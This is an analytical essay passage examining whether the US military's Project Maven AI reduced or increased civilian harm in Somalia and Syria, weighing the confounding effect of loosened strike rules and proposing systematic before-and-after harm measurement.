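Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars study published jointly with The Intercept on 18 November, examined the claim that military AI spares civilians by looking at Somalia, where US forces had fought al-Shabaab with raids and drone strikes for over a decade. Manson reports that Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Developers had trained its first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, and the official in charge of integrating Maven told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced and found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

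This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that AI has already saved lives in war. The title of the Intercept version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the order of events, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI caused the rise.

Earlier in 2017, the Trump administration had declared parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities", which meant commanders no longer needed White House approval for each strike, as Truthout reported. General Thomas Waldhauser, who led Africa Command, said he would keep Obama's near-certainty standard anyway, so it is unclear how far the rules changed in practice. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia* counts 48 strikes in Obama's eight years and 219 in Trump's first four, a rise from 6 a year to about 55.

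If one strike in ten killed a civilian in both periods, the number of deadly strikes would rise ninefold even if the software had no effect. Dividing deaths by strikes corrects for the increase in strikes, but if Maven helped the force find more targets, some of that increase is an effect of AI, and deaths per strike won't show that effect. Looser rules can also raise the number of deaths per strike by allowing attacks closer to homes, so a change in the rules could have concealed it if Maven did prevent some deaths.

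The timing doesn't point clearly to Maven either. Amnesty International alleged that US strikes killed two civilians in October 2017 and three farmers in November, before Maven arrived, and five more people on 6 December. An official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Amnesty's conclusions were incorrect (*AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*). According to The Intercept (2025), civilian casualty counts also rose in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen after Trump relaxed the targeting rules. However, Maven also reached Iraq and Syria in December 2017.

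Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing forces that had Maven with others that did not, under the same rules. Suppose casualties per strike rose from 0.2 to 0.5 where crews used Maven, and from 0.2 to 0.4 where they didn't. The rules would explain 0.2 of the increase, and Maven might explain the remaining 0.1. This comparison requires a record of which strikes the software influenced, but the number of strikes Maven aided is still classified.

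The military may not have a record of which strikes involved AI. When Airwars asked about one fatal strike, Central Command replied that there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting, but added that it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among 85 that one of its own officials had linked to AI. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found that none had looked into the technology used to select the target.

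Even the number of strikes is uncertain. *Appendix A* (2023), a data supplement from a human rights institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, used Airwars' records to list 329 likely US air strikes on al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda in Somalia. Africa Command had claimed 245 of them. If another air force carried out some of the other 84, any rate of deaths per US strike would be wrong.

### The van at Barisha

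Maven reportedly played a role in a strike near Barisha, in north-western Syria, in October 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of their surveillance was trained on it. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was travelling home from an olive press with two friends. According to Shabibi, who relies on Manson's book for Maven's role, Maven detected their vehicle, which the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit the vehicle, killing both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

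As far as anyone has reported, the software correctly detected a vehicle moving near the raid, but it could not show the commander that the men inside had spent the day pressing olives. A human spotter might have prompted the same attack, so the case doesn't establish that AI made the decision worse. Still, it shows that detecting more objects can endanger more people when the force has no time to learn who those people are.

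The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. In any comparison based on the military's original finding, Barisha would count as a strike with no civilian casualties and as a success for Maven.

### Measuring the same harm before and after

Dorsey wants numbers to play a smaller part in judging proportionality, but she also proposes measuring harm more systematically. She wants armed forces to assess the same kinds of harm after a strike as they forecast before it, and to use the differences in planning later strikes. If the estimate covers deaths, injuries and damage to a water main, the later assessment should cover all three. She thinks the duty to take precautions arguably requires this. The law on this is unsettled, but a force that never checks its forecasts will find it hard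 to show that it did everything feasible to avoid harm.

An air force can check its casualty estimates against hospital records, phone interviews and lists of the dead when it can't send investigators into a town that the enemy holds. Airwars identified most of the victims at Minab by name without American help.

It can also be hard to tell which side caused a death. After fighting around Jamaame, in southern Somalia, in November 2025, residents reported that US strikes had killed 10 to 12 civilians. Africa Command confirmed strikes on 14 and 15 November but found the evidence of civilian harm insufficient, and it did not say whether it had interviewed witnesses, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths there between 16 and 18 November, from both ground fighting and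 air strikes. An investigator might have to mark such a case as unresolved, because counting it as zero would make the estimates look more accurate than they are.

Dorsey's broad list of harms makes it harder to compare estimates with outcomes. About 22,800 people left the Jamaame area in three days, and nobody could assign each family's departure to a particular bomb. A force could compare estimated and actual deaths, injuries and building damage for each strike, and track displacement across a whole district.

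Cost is a weaker objection, because analysts don't need to investigate every strike. They could investigate a random sample of 300 of the 13,000 targets in Iran (about 2%). If strikes on 60 of those had harmed civilians, the share for all 13,000 would probably be between about 15% and 25%. The sample has to be random, though. For *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, CNA's researchers sorted thousands of harmful incidents by cause. This helps to show what goes wrong, but it can't show how often strikes harm civilians, because it leaves out the strikes that didn't.

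Officers may also fear that a record of low estimates and high death tolls will end up in court. Some might respond by inflating every estimate, which would make the estimates less useful. A force could reduce this temptation by publishing only totals for each kind of strike and reserving individual files for investigators. Totals would also help the enemy little, since they needn't reveal locations or sources.

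Such data could settle several arguments that now rest on anecdotes:

| Question | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Can a commander rely on the estimates? | Estimates and casualties checked on the ground, for each kind of strike |
| Is a "low" result safe? | The share of "low" strikes that harmed civilians |
| Does AI reduce harm? | The same comparison for strikes planned with and without it, under the same rules |
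| Do commanders stop the wrong strikes? | The plans they rejected, and what later evidence showed about those targets |

Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism used Airwars data to review 884 US and coalition air operations in four countries between 2007 and May 2025. It found that night attacks caused the largest share of civilian casualties (reported in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*). Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, explained that a suspect is easier to find at home at night, when his family is there too. US planners often choose night to protect people in schools and markets. Without the estimates for those operations, nobody outside the military can tell whether planners foresaw and accepted the deaths, or whether the night figures in their tables are too low.

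In 2025, US Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, but it still announces strikes, including at least 104 in Somalia in 2026 by the start of December, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).
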